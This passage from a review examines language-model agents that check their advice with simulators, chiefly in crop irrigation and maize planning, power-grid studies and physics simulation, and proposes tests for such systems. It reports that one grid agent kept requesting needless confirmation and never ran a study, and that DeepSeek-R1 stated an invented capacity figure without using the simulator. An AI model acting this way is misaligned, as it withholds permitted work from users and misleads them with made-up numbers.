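| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 70 mm on Sunday morning | 55 mm on Saturday morning |
| Largest deficit | 62 mm, past the limit of 60 | 55 mm |
| Water lost below the roots | 8 mm | None |

The model's advice depends on which outputs the software returns. If it returned only the deficit, the output would show that Sunday is too late, but the model might still recommend 70 mm. Applying that much on Saturday would waste 15 mm.

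Checking the same advice against documents would reveal less. A local guide may confirm that farmers should irrigate before half the usable water is gone, but it contains no calculation for a field that was 40 mm short on Monday and then had 20 mm of rain. In India, the standard guides are called Packages of Practices. *Agri-SAGE* (Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these cover a whole climatic zone and come out before the season starts, so they can't account for a drought in August. Documents do contain information that a crop simulator leaves out, such as which fertilisers local farmers can find and afford.

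General knowledge can lead a model to recommend the opposite of what a particular process needs. Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, asked GPT-4o how to grow drug crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres. Without a simulator, it suggested cooling the solution more slowly, at perhaps 3 °C an hour instead of 5.25, to give the crystals more time to grow. A simulation of that process produced larger crystals at the faster rate. The system then recommended cooling even faster than 5.25 °C an hour, which needed another run to check because it was outside the two rates compared. Across five tasks, the simulations confirmed 76% of the model's hypotheses.

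### Ten seasons of maize in Mandya

Balasubramaniam and colleagues used the loop to plan a full maize season in Mandya, a dry and drought-prone part of southern India, for each year from 2015 to 2024. The language model, a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, first received relevant passages from about 1,000 research papers and from official local guidance. Each plan set the sowing date, the dates and amounts of irrigation and fertiliser, and other work such as mulching.

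A translation layer turned each plan into commands for APSIM, a widely used crop simulator, which calculated the crop's growth day by day. The language model received only three of APSIM's many results: grain yield, water stress and nitrogen stress. The stress measures indicate what to change, since a crop short of water needs different remedies from one short of nitrogen.

The researchers compared three reasoning methods:

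- Plan-and-Solve has the model diagnose what went wrong with its last plan, write a new one and simulate it. It starts every year from scratch.
- Tree of Thoughts has the model draft three different plans, weigh them against the weather forecast and send only the best one to APSIM. This takes about three times as many tokens per decision.
- Reflexion adds a memory to Plan-and-Solve. After each season the model writes down lessons, for example that sowing in mid-June fails in drought years, and reads them before planning the next season.

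They ran every setting ten times and compared the average yields with those from the fixed local guidance, simulated in the same weather.

| Method | Mean yield, 2015–2024 (kg per hectare) | Gain over fixed guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed local guidance | 8,110 | |
| Plan-and-Solve | 9,045 | 935 (11.5%) |
| Tree of Thoughts | 9,262 | 1,152 (14.2%) |
| Reflexion | 9,002 | 892 (11.0%) |

There was little to gain after three or four rounds of feedback, and the researchers stopped at four.

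Not all of these gains come from the simulator's feedback. Tree of Thoughts often produced its best plan in the first round, before APSIM had returned any results. In those cases, the gains came from the documents, the forecast and the comparison of alternatives, and the simulator only measured them. In later rounds, the model could revise a plan after seeing how it performed in the season's actual weather, an advantage no farmer has.

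In 2019, a year of severe drought, the fixed guidance yielded 7,022 kg per hectare. Tree of Thoughts averaged 8,406 kg over its ten runs, 1,384 kg more. A separate case study of the same season gives 8,825 kg for Tree of Thoughts, 8,168 for Plan-and-Solve and 7,988 for Reflexion. Its Tree of Thoughts figure is 419 kg above the ten-run average, so the case study is more useful for showing how a plan succeeded than for measuring how well the method usually does.

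In the case study, Tree of Thoughts moved sowing from mid-June to 15 May, and the crop matured before the worst of the drought. Plan-and-Solve began with standard timing, and the crop suffered as much as it did under the fixed guidance. In the study's clearest example of a simulation changing the advice, the model revised this plan after APSIM reported high water stress, adding a thick mulch to slow evaporation and switching to a nitrate fertiliser that dissolves even in dry soil.

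Balasubramaniam and colleagues explain Reflexion's result in two incompatible ways. In the text, they attribute it to Reflexion's memory of past seasons, which led it to add manure and till deeply on the first try. But in their summary table, they write that Reflexion relied on the simulator's feedback because it had never encountered a drought. We therefore can't tell from the case study whether the memory helped.

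### Irrigation with parts of the loop removed

In *Mímir*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the loop's contribution more directly. Their system schedules irrigation once a day, using only information available at the time. They tested it on past data for crops including maize in Texas and Colorado. Its soil model works like the farmer's checkbook, except that it tracks stored water instead of the deficit.

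The language model proposes an amount of water and can revise it for up to three rounds in response to simulated results. A conventional program then simulates several nearby amounts, including zero, and picks the one that breaks the fewest physical limits. Ties go to the amount with the lowest combined score for water use, crop stress, runoff and drainage. The language model never controls the pump. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, a 2026 review of heating and cooling research, similarly describes proposals that stay subject to simulation, optimisation or human review as more credible than unconstrained control by a language model.

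Removing the simulator raised the cost from 149.5 to 730.5 and cut irrigation by 86%, presumably because the system had no forecast of how stress would build up over the following days. Removing only the revision step raised the cost from 109.1 to 180.5. The two experiments used different data, so the increases aren't comparable. The second is better evidence for the value of revising advice, since the simulator and the final selection stayed in place. The complete system had a cost of 100.9, compared with 134.3 for the farmer's own rule of irrigating once half the usable water is gone.

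### Asking before a power-grid study

The simulator had complete inputs in all these examples, but a user's request often leaves some out. Before a wind farm or a data centre connects to a power grid, engineers have to study whether the grid can support it. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that runs these studies from requests in ordinary language. It needs the connection point, the power in megawatts and the type of installation. If any of these is missing, a fixed rule returns a question before the language model receives the request.

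Once the request is complete, a simulator calculates the voltages and the load on each line, then repeats the calculation with one piece of equipment out of service at a time. Solar farms and similar installations can go through further stability tests. The simulated results determine whether the connection passes, and the language model writes the explanation.

Shamseldein tested the agent, running on DeepSeek-V3, with 50 requests about a standard test network. It chose the right tool, or correctly chose none, 84% of the time. An earlier version had responded correctly to only two of the 15 requests with a missing field. With a stricter rule for asking about missing fields, the agent responded correctly to all 15. This is encouraging but not surprising, since the rule checks for exactly those fields.

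Strictness also made the agent ask for confirmation it didn't need, which accounted for most of its remaining mistakes. It handled only 11 of the 16 complete requests correctly. In a small trial with GPT-4o, the agent kept asking for confirmation on all eight complete requests and never ran a study. These scores measure only the choice of tool. Shamseldein has not yet compared the agent's numerical results with reference studies of the quality that utilities use.

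A model may not use a simulator even when one is available. When asked how much load one connection point could take, DeepSeek-R1 answered about 127 MW without running a simulation. The limit calculated by the simulator was 3.9 MW. In response, Shamseldein added three safeguards: instructions not to invent figures, a rule that sends questions about capacity straight to the simulator, and a scan of the final reply for numbers that no tool had produced.

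A test of the second and third safeguards found no invented figures with or without them, so it can't show that they work. It used only eight capacity questions per model, and a model that invents a figure in 10% of its answers would have a 43% chance of inventing none in eight. The safeguards did make replies faster, cutting DeepSeek-R1's average time from 94 seconds to 28.

### Filling the gaps without asking

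*A Self-Correcting Multi-Agent Framework for Language-Based Physics Simulation and Explanation*, by Park, Moon and Ryu, describes MCP-SIM, which takes the opposite approach and never asks the user anything. The system uses GPT-4o to turn a request into a physics simulation. One component fills in any shapes, materials and boundary conditions the request leaves out. Others write the code, run it and repair it when it fails.

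On twelve tasks, many with details deliberately left out, GPT-4 solved six when it wrote the code in one attempt. Adding the component that fills in missing details raised the total to eight, adding error diagnosis raised it to ten, and the full system, MCP-SIM, solved all twelve. The hardest request was a single sentence about a crack spreading through a square with a circle in the middle, with no material, size or load given. MCP-SIM needed ten rounds of repair for this task, although a figure caption in the same paper gives a maximum of five for any task. The resulting crack path was similar to one from an established simulation program.

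A simulation counted as successful if the code ran, the calculation converged and the result was physically plausible. These tests cannot show whether the system chose the material the user had in mind. That may not matter to a student who wants to see how cracks spread, but an engineer who wants to know whether a particular part will break could get a convincing answer about a different part. MCP-SIM's reports do describe the physical model and conditions it used, which gives an attentive user a chance to object. Still, a wrong guess by MCP-SIM is harder to notice than a needless question from Grid-Mind, because the resulting simulation looks complete.

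### Other places where context goes missing

If the farmer asks only about "the field", a system that fills gaps without saying so may simulate the wrong one. Even when the request is complete, information can be lost when the advice is translated into simulator inputs. Suppose the advice is "a good soaking on Saturday" and the translation layer enters 55 mm without showing the farmer that number. The 55 mm passes the check, but the farmer applies 80 mm, and 25 mm drains away. Showing the farmer the exact inputs would prevent this.

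Language models can accurately translate descriptions into simulator input when the input format leaves little freedom. *Using large language models for enhancing accessibility for Monte Carlo photon transport* reports that a system with a fixed template turned descriptions of light-transport simulations into input files with 98% accuracy. Software can also reject impossible values before a run, such as 5,500 mm of irrigation, but this check would miss a plausible amount entered for the wrong field.

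The simulator's inputs may also be wrong. Suppose its soil data list 120 mm of usable water for the east field, but the true figure is 100 mm. The farmer's limit is then 50 mm, and irrigation is due on Friday. Advice to irrigate on Saturday will still pass the simulator's check, and more rounds won't help because every run uses the same soil data.

A model can work out some missing facts from a simulator's output. In *AutoEnergyDesign*, Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti (2026) had Claude models design the energy supply of an office building in Naples. After each change, a simulator calculated a year of operation and the cost over 25 years, and the software kept the change only if the cost fell. With 50 simulations per attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best design in the study, at €3.53 million, in all ten attempts. When the researchers withheld a file of prices and technical data, it still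 did so in eight. The simulator printed a breakdown of costs after every run, so the model could work out most of the information in the file.

But feedback doesn't correct every false belief. In two attempts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 settled early on a heat pump that was too large and never tested a smaller one again. Those designs cost about €136,000 more than the best one.

A simulator can't supply facts about the user's situation that nobody has entered. *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare measure of how much such facts matter. Its simulator stands in for a person with type 1 diabetes and scores the treatment afterwards instead of checking it in advance. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards time in the target glucose range, few lows and steady levels. Over 212 three-day tasks with no reports of meals or other events, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 73.5 with hourly decisions.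 OpenAPS, an open-source dosing program, averaged 71.2 with decisions every 15 minutes.

For two of the situations, the researchers varied what the model knew. These are its scores with hourly decisions.

| Information available | Leaking insulin delivery | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Device readings and its own records | 55.2 | 82.1 |
| Also meal times and carbohydrates | 60.1 | 96.3 |
| Also written reports of other events | 98.4 | 97.9 |

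Each score comes from a single run, but some of the differences are large. The full reports added 43.2 points with a leak. Deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours, with only device readings, added 10.5. Which fact mattered depended on the problem. Meal reports accounted for most of the gain during exercise but helped little with a leak.

In another task with a recurring leak and a faulty sensor, the model repeatedly blamed the insulin's weak effect on unreported food or changing needs. About 13 hours after the leak began, the model replaced the part that delivers insulin under the skin, and delivery recovered from 15% to 100%. The leak returned on each of the next two days, but the model kept giving more insulin and didn't replace the part again. It scored 47.4, and OpenAPS scored 66.2.

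## What a passed simulation does and does not show

Advice to give the east field 55 mm of water on Saturday morning passes the simulator's check because the simulated soil never gets too dry and no water drains away. The real field can still do worse than the simulated one. The plan may have relied on weather nobody could have foreseen or on something the simulator ignores. The simulator may also be wrong about the crop, or the model may have misread the farmer's request before the simulation began.

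### Planning with weather nobody had seen yet

Balasubramaniam and colleagues planned the 2019 maize season with its recorded weather already in APSIM, but a farmer deciding in May whether to sow early could not have known that a drought was coming. Early sowing might still be a good general rule. To find out, the researchers would have to set the rule in advance and test it on other years.

*Agri-SCHOLAR*, an October 2026 study by largely the same team, removes most of this hindsight. Its system gives new advice every week and first rebuilds the weather file from three parts:

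- the recorded weather up to that day
- a forecast for the next seven days
- for the rest of the season, the recorded weather of a similar past year

The researchers made the forecasts by adding errors to the true weather. A forecast τ days ahead shows a wet day as dry, or a dry day as wet, with probability 0.05 × τ^0.7, which is 5% for the first day and about 20% for the seventh. The typical temperature error grows from 0.9 to 1.9 °C.

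To choose the past year, the system compares the season so far with every year since 1980 on three features: a Pacific sea-temperature index, recent rainfall and recent maximum temperatures. It expresses each feature as a number of standard deviations from its average. If z_j is the current value of feature j, Z_ij its value in year i and ω_j its weight, the distance is

d_i = √( Σ_j ω_j (Z_ij − z_j)² )

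Suppose the weights are equal and the current season scores 1.0, −1.0 and 0.5. A year with scores of 0.8, −1.2 and 0.3 is at a distance of 0.2, and a year that differs only in having a rainfall score of +1.0 is at 1.15, so the system would use the first.

A small language model then sets limits on that week's fertiliser and irrigation. An optimiser tries dozens of schedules within those limits in APSIM and picks the most profitable one after subtracting penalties for environmental damage, such as nitrogen washed out of the soil. The system issues only the current week's action and repeats the process the next week. After harvest, the researchers replayed all the issued actions in APSIM with the recorded weather. These are the averages over 11 seasons, 2015 to 2025.

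| Region | Yield, fixed guidance (kg per hectare) | Yield, weekly advice | Gain | Profit per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigated | 6,478 | 7,461 | 15.2% | $5,959 → $7,025 |
| Rainfed | 5,909 | 7,235 | 22.4% | $5,715 → $7,037 |

The weekly advice had the higher simulated yield in every season in both regions, so a system doesn't need to know the whole season's weather to beat fixed guidance in APSIM. But the artificial forecasts are probably easier to plan with than real ones, because they scatter around the true weather, whereas a real forecast can be wrong in the same direction all week. The researchers leave tests with real forecasts to future work. Because the optimiser uses a single past year, it also plans for only one future and can't account for a small chance of disaster.

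Inaccurate weather data is likely to matter most in drought years. *Seasonal forecasting of green water components and crop yield of summer crops* compares maize yields simulated from seasonal forecasts with yields simulated from recorded weather in Serbia and Austria. The error was below 10% except in the extremely hot and dry season of 2012, when the forecasts gave yields far too low at one site.

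The fixed guidance is also a weak baseline. In 2023, 332 mm of rain fell in the irrigated region by the fourth week after sowing, yet the guidance still called for irrigation in weeks 0, 2 and 4. The weekly advice called for irrigation only once, in week 6, and its simulated yield was 11,028 kg per hectare, compared with 8,519 for the fixed guidance. A farmer who looked at the soil would presumably have skipped some of those early irrigations too.

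A simple rule that responds to the soil is a harder baseline to beat than the recorded irrigation schedule. In the Mímir study by Liu and colleagues, replaying the recorded schedule had a cost of 791, compared with 134 for such a rule and 101 for the system, so the rule alone achieved most of the system's apparent gain. Some of the records came from trials that deliberately limited irrigation, which makes them a poor guide to how well farmers manage.

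### Schedules that suit only the simulator

An optimiser keeps any plan that raises its score, even if the plan works only because the simulator leaves something out. The language model sets limits that are supposed to prevent this. The researchers tested these limits by first replacing them with loose ones that stayed the same every week, and then removing all upper limits. The table shows averages for the irrigated region.

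| Limits on each dose | Yield (kg per hectare) | Profit per hectare | Environmental penalty per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by the language model | 7,461 | $7,025 | $267 |
| Loose and fixed | 7,615 | $7,200 | $321 |
| None | 7,083 | $1,683 | $1,234 |

Without limits, mean profit fell by 76%. In the week of sowing in 2019, the optimiser applied 6,062 kg of nitrogen per hectare and about 6,000 mm of water. The simulated crop yielded 6,927 kg per hectare, the same as with either set of limits, and the season ended in a loss of $2,887 per hectare.

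*Agri-SCHOLAR* presents the large nitrogen dose as exploitation of the simulator, but poor searching seems a better explanation. The score subtracted the cost of nitrogen, and at the study's prices that dose cost about $3,900 per hectare, while the grain sold for about $7,200. A far smaller dose would almost certainly have scored better in APSIM as well. In a season with 18 weekly decisions, the optimiser tries 93 schedules in the first week, which is very few when the doses have no upper limit.

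The loose limits give clearer evidence of exploitation. In 2019 the optimiser applied 190 kg of nitrogen per hectare at planting, when seedlings can take up very little. Urea close to germinating seed can also release ammonia that injures the seed, and APSIM doesn't model that injury. In 2024 the optimiser recommended 2.8 kg per hectare in one week, too little to spread evenly with ordinary equipment.

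Yet simulated profit was $175 (2.5%) higher with loose limits than with the language model's limits. The difference varied so much between seasons, from $3,875 worse to $3,589 better, that its standard error is about $650. The APSIM simulations therefore showed no reliable difference between advice that a farmer could follow and advice that included impossible doses. The researchers prefer the language model's limits on agronomic grounds, and they conclude that "simulated gains are not evidence of better advice".

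A simulator's score doesn't reflect what the simulator leaves out, so someone has to look at the plan itself, even when it was made within the language model's limits. For example, the 2023 plan includes 26 kg of straw per hectare between the rows to save soil moisture. That is 2.6 grams per square metre, which would leave the soil almost bare.

The choice of score can hide a problem in the same way. Balasubramaniam and colleagues scored plans on yield alone, so the 5,000 kg of manure per hectare that one of their methods added in 2019 did not lower its score.

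### One simulator to choose and to grade

Both maize studies used APSIM to help choose the advice and then to evaluate it, and neither tested the advice on a real crop. Rerunning a season with its recorded weather shows when advice depended on a lucky guess about rain, but not when it depended on an error in APSIM, because the rerun contains the same error.

Searching for the best plan makes this worse. Suppose ten plans would all actually yield 7,000 kg per hectare, and the simulator's errors for them are independent, with a standard deviation of 500 kg. The simulated yield of the plan that looks best will then be about 770 kg too high on average, because the search picks the plan with the largest upward error. Errors for similar plans tend to be similar, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it still gives a plan found by search an unfair advantage over fixed guidance.

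Some errors cancel when the simulator compares two plans. If APSIM overestimates every yield by a fifth, the better plan still ranks higher. If it overestimates how much maize benefits from nitrogen in week 4, the error mainly affects the plan that applies nitrogen that week, and the ranking could be wrong.

The simulated yields look high. The researchers took their grain price from a government report that projects a maize yield of 3,696 kg per hectare, while fixed guidance yielded 6,478 in APSIM's irrigated region. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the projection presumably includes farmers with poor soil or little fertiliser. Still, the simulated yield is 75% higher, which suggests that real fields suffer losses that the simulation leaves out.

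Grading the advice in a different simulator would catch some of these errors. In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to manage maize in one crop simulator and then tested it in another. In four of the six possible transfers among three simulators, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. Switching simulators also changed the location, the available actions and the information in the prompt, so differences in how the simulators model maize growth may not fully explain the result. Two simulators can also share a mistake, such as leaving out armyworms.

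### How well crop models predict real yields

Modellers calibrate a crop simulator to a place by adjusting its parameters, such as how much warmth a variety needs before it flowers, until the simulated crops match measured ones. This can work well with good local data. *Ensemble yield simulations* reports that the simulator APSIM, calibrated for one maize variety, predicted flowering to within about a day and yields to within 600 to 800 kg per hectare, generally an error below 10%. *NDRL* (2025) calibrated another simulator, DSSAT, with field data from one farm in Xinjiang, China, before using it to plan irrigation and nitrogen for cotton. The calibrated simulator's yield errors were 5.0% for 2023 and 2.7% for 2024.

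Crop models make larger errors when they are calibrated with less data. *Can Crop Models Identify Critical Gaps in Genetics, Environment, and Management Interactions?* compares 23 maize models at four sites in France, the United States, Brazil and Tanzania. The middle half of the simulated yields covered a range 2 to 4 tonnes per hectare wide when the modellers had little information for calibration, and about 1 tonne wide when they had detailed information. *Options for calibrating CERES-maize genotype specific parameters under data-scarce environments* reports that accuracy fell each time the researchers removed two of their eight field experiments from the calibration.

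Many places have no such experiments. *Simulations using APSIM suggest that Conservation Agriculture sustains protein yield*, a study in northern Mozambique, set APSIM's maize parameters from published articles and national yield statistics, and relied on expert opinion for pigeonpea yields. This brings the average yield close to the right level, but a national average contains little information about how one more irrigation would affect yield on one farm.

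"Acceptable" errors can be large. In a West African test of APSIM on pearl millet, *Assessing yield stability of pearl millet and rice cropping systems*, the typical yield error was 0.19 tonnes per hectare, or 46%. The observed yields themselves had a standard deviation of 0.18 tonnes. One common measure of a model's efficiency is

efficiency = 1 − (typical error)² / (standard deviation of observed yields)²

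A perfect model scores 1, and predicting the average yield every time scores about 0. The millet figures give a score of roughly −0.1. The researchers judged the errors acceptable, partly because simulated and observed yields didn't differ significantly, but a model can pass that test by being right on average even if it is wrong about each field. *Crop modeling suggests limited transpiration would increase yield of sorghum* reports a typical APSIM error of 2 tonnes per hectare for sorghum trials in Kansas.

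Advice depends on how the options rank, and small errors can change that ranking too. *Simulating adaptation strategies to offset potential impacts of climate variability and change* lists observed yields for three maize varieties in Embu County, Kenya, alongside simulated yields from a model calibrated on trials there.

| Variety | Observed (kg per hectare) | DSSAT | APSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| H511 | 4,677 | 4,429 | 4,654 |
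| H513 | 5,283 | 5,028 | 4,597 |
| Katumani | 4,061 | 4,059 | 3,911 |

APSIM's errors are 13% or less, yet it predicts a slightly higher yield for H511 than for H513, which yielded about 600 kg more in the field. DSSAT ranked the two varieties correctly, but a farmer who chose between them using APSIM's figures would have picked the lower-yielding one.

These errors matter for *Agri-SCHOLAR* because its researchers have not yet calibrated APSIM against field trials in their two regions. Local experts supplied the soil data. The average gain in the irrigated region, 983 kg per hectare, is not much larger than the error of a well-calibrated maize model. Part of the error should cancel in the comparison, so the gain could well be real, but a simulation alone can't establish whether it is.

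Calibration also can't fully correct structural error, where the equations describe a process badly or leave it out. AquaCrop, the crop model in the study of seasonal forecasts, is known to simulate severe water stress poorly, and the researchers suggest this is one reason for the bad result in 2012. Adjusting the parameters to fit a drought might make predictions for ordinary years less accurate.

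The simulation leaves out other causes of loss. The weekly advisories include warnings about weeds, fall armyworm and leaf blight, but the study's simulated yields and profits don't include losses from any of them. If extra nitrogen produced a leafier crop that attracted more pests, the results would show only the benefit. A broken pump or a late delivery of urea would not be reflected in the results either.

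### Changing the prompt and running the season again

None of these maize studies rewords a farmer's request, or removes a fact from it, and then repeats both the advice and the checking. In *Agri-SCHOLAR*, software writes the system's description of the field from weather, soil and crop data, so there is no farmer's wording to vary.

Gui and colleagues trained their model on prompts that listed 15 facts about a field, such as soil moisture, rainfall and the crop's growth stage. They then changed the list and ran the same 128 simulated maize seasons again. A score of 0 means the model did only as well as doing nothing all season, and 1 means it did as well as a cautious set of fixed rules.

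| Prompt | Trained model | Same model before training |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 facts | 5.42 | 3.07 |
| Labels replaced with synonyms | 4.89 | 2.68 |
| Labels replaced with codes and a glossary | 5.02 | 2.17 |
| No weather | 5.35 | 3.57 |
| No record of past fertiliser and irrigation | 4.35 | 2.05 |
| No soil moisture or soil nutrients | 0.94 | 1.39 |

Renaming the labels lowered the trained model's score by about a tenth, and removing the soil data lowered it by more than four fifths. Without the soil data, the model did worse on average than before training, though one of the three training runs did better. Training on complete prompts had apparently taught the model to rely on the soil data but not what to do when they were missing.

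However, asking for the soil moisture could not have helped the model, because it had to choose an action from a menu and the software replaced any other reply with a default action. The prompts were also tidy lists, so the test does not show how the model would handle a farmer who writes "it's been pretty dry since the weekend." Larger models may handle both kinds of prompt better.

### A test for the irrigation request

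A fuller test would combine altered requests with two simulations. The system would run its own check using the figures it took from the request or assumed. The tester would run a second simulation of the true field, which the system would never see.

The missing soil reading shows why both are necessary. Suppose the farmer leaves out Monday's reading, and the model assumes, without stating it, that the east field was 40 mm short of full. It recommends 55 mm on Saturday morning, and the plan passes the model's own simulation, which starts from the same 40 mm. The tester then tries three possible values for the true reading.

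| True shortfall on Monday morning | Right day | Result of 55 mm on Saturday morning |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mm | Wednesday | Past the limit since Wednesday, 75 mm short by Saturday |
| 40 mm | Saturday | No problem |
| 20 mm | The following Tuesday | 20 mm drains away |

The system's own check passes every time, but the plan suits only one of the three fields. The tester can summarise this as a false pass rate:

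false pass rate = plans that pass the system's check but fail on the true field / plans that pass the system's check

Here it is two thirds. If the model asks for the reading, a simulated farmer supplies the true value and the test continues. A conditional answer counts as right if it gives a suitable day for each of the three readings. The test also has to include complete requests, because otherwise a model that always asks would look perfect.

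The same design works for the other changes to the request. If the farmer writes "the field" and means the west one, a plan for Saturday passes when simulated with the east field's figures, even though the west field exceeded its limit on Wednesday. If the farmer types 2 mm of rain instead of 20, the result depends on where the simulator gets its rainfall figure. Irrigation on Thursday will pass if the simulator uses the typed figure. If the simulator is connected to a rain gauge, it will show that some of the water would drain away, and the model can then ask about the difference between the two figures.

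When rewording the prompt, the tester should record the model's advice as well as whether it passes. Giving the field 48 mm on Friday morning also keeps the soil within its limit and wastes no water. A model that recommends Saturday for one wording and Friday for another would therefore pass both times, and the pass rate would not reveal its sensitivity to wording. In this case, the difference hardly matters to the crop.

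Fifty simulated fields would make a reasonable start. For each field, the test would run the original request, four rewordings and the three faulty versions five times each, both with and without the simulator, for a total of 4,000 conversations. The runs without the simulator show whether checking makes the advice steadier or only makes it look more reliable. The repeats separate the effect of wording from random variation. Even at temperature 0, 6 of 128 seasons came out differently when Gui and colleagues ran one trained model on two machines with different drivers.

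The tester's simulation should use a different crop model from the system's own, so that a mistaken equation behind the system's plan doesn't also distort the test. Even then, the test only measures how the system handles the request, and showing a yield gain requires evidence from real plots. A farmer could divide a field into strips, randomly assign each strip to the system's advice or the usual rule, and weigh the grain from each at harvest.
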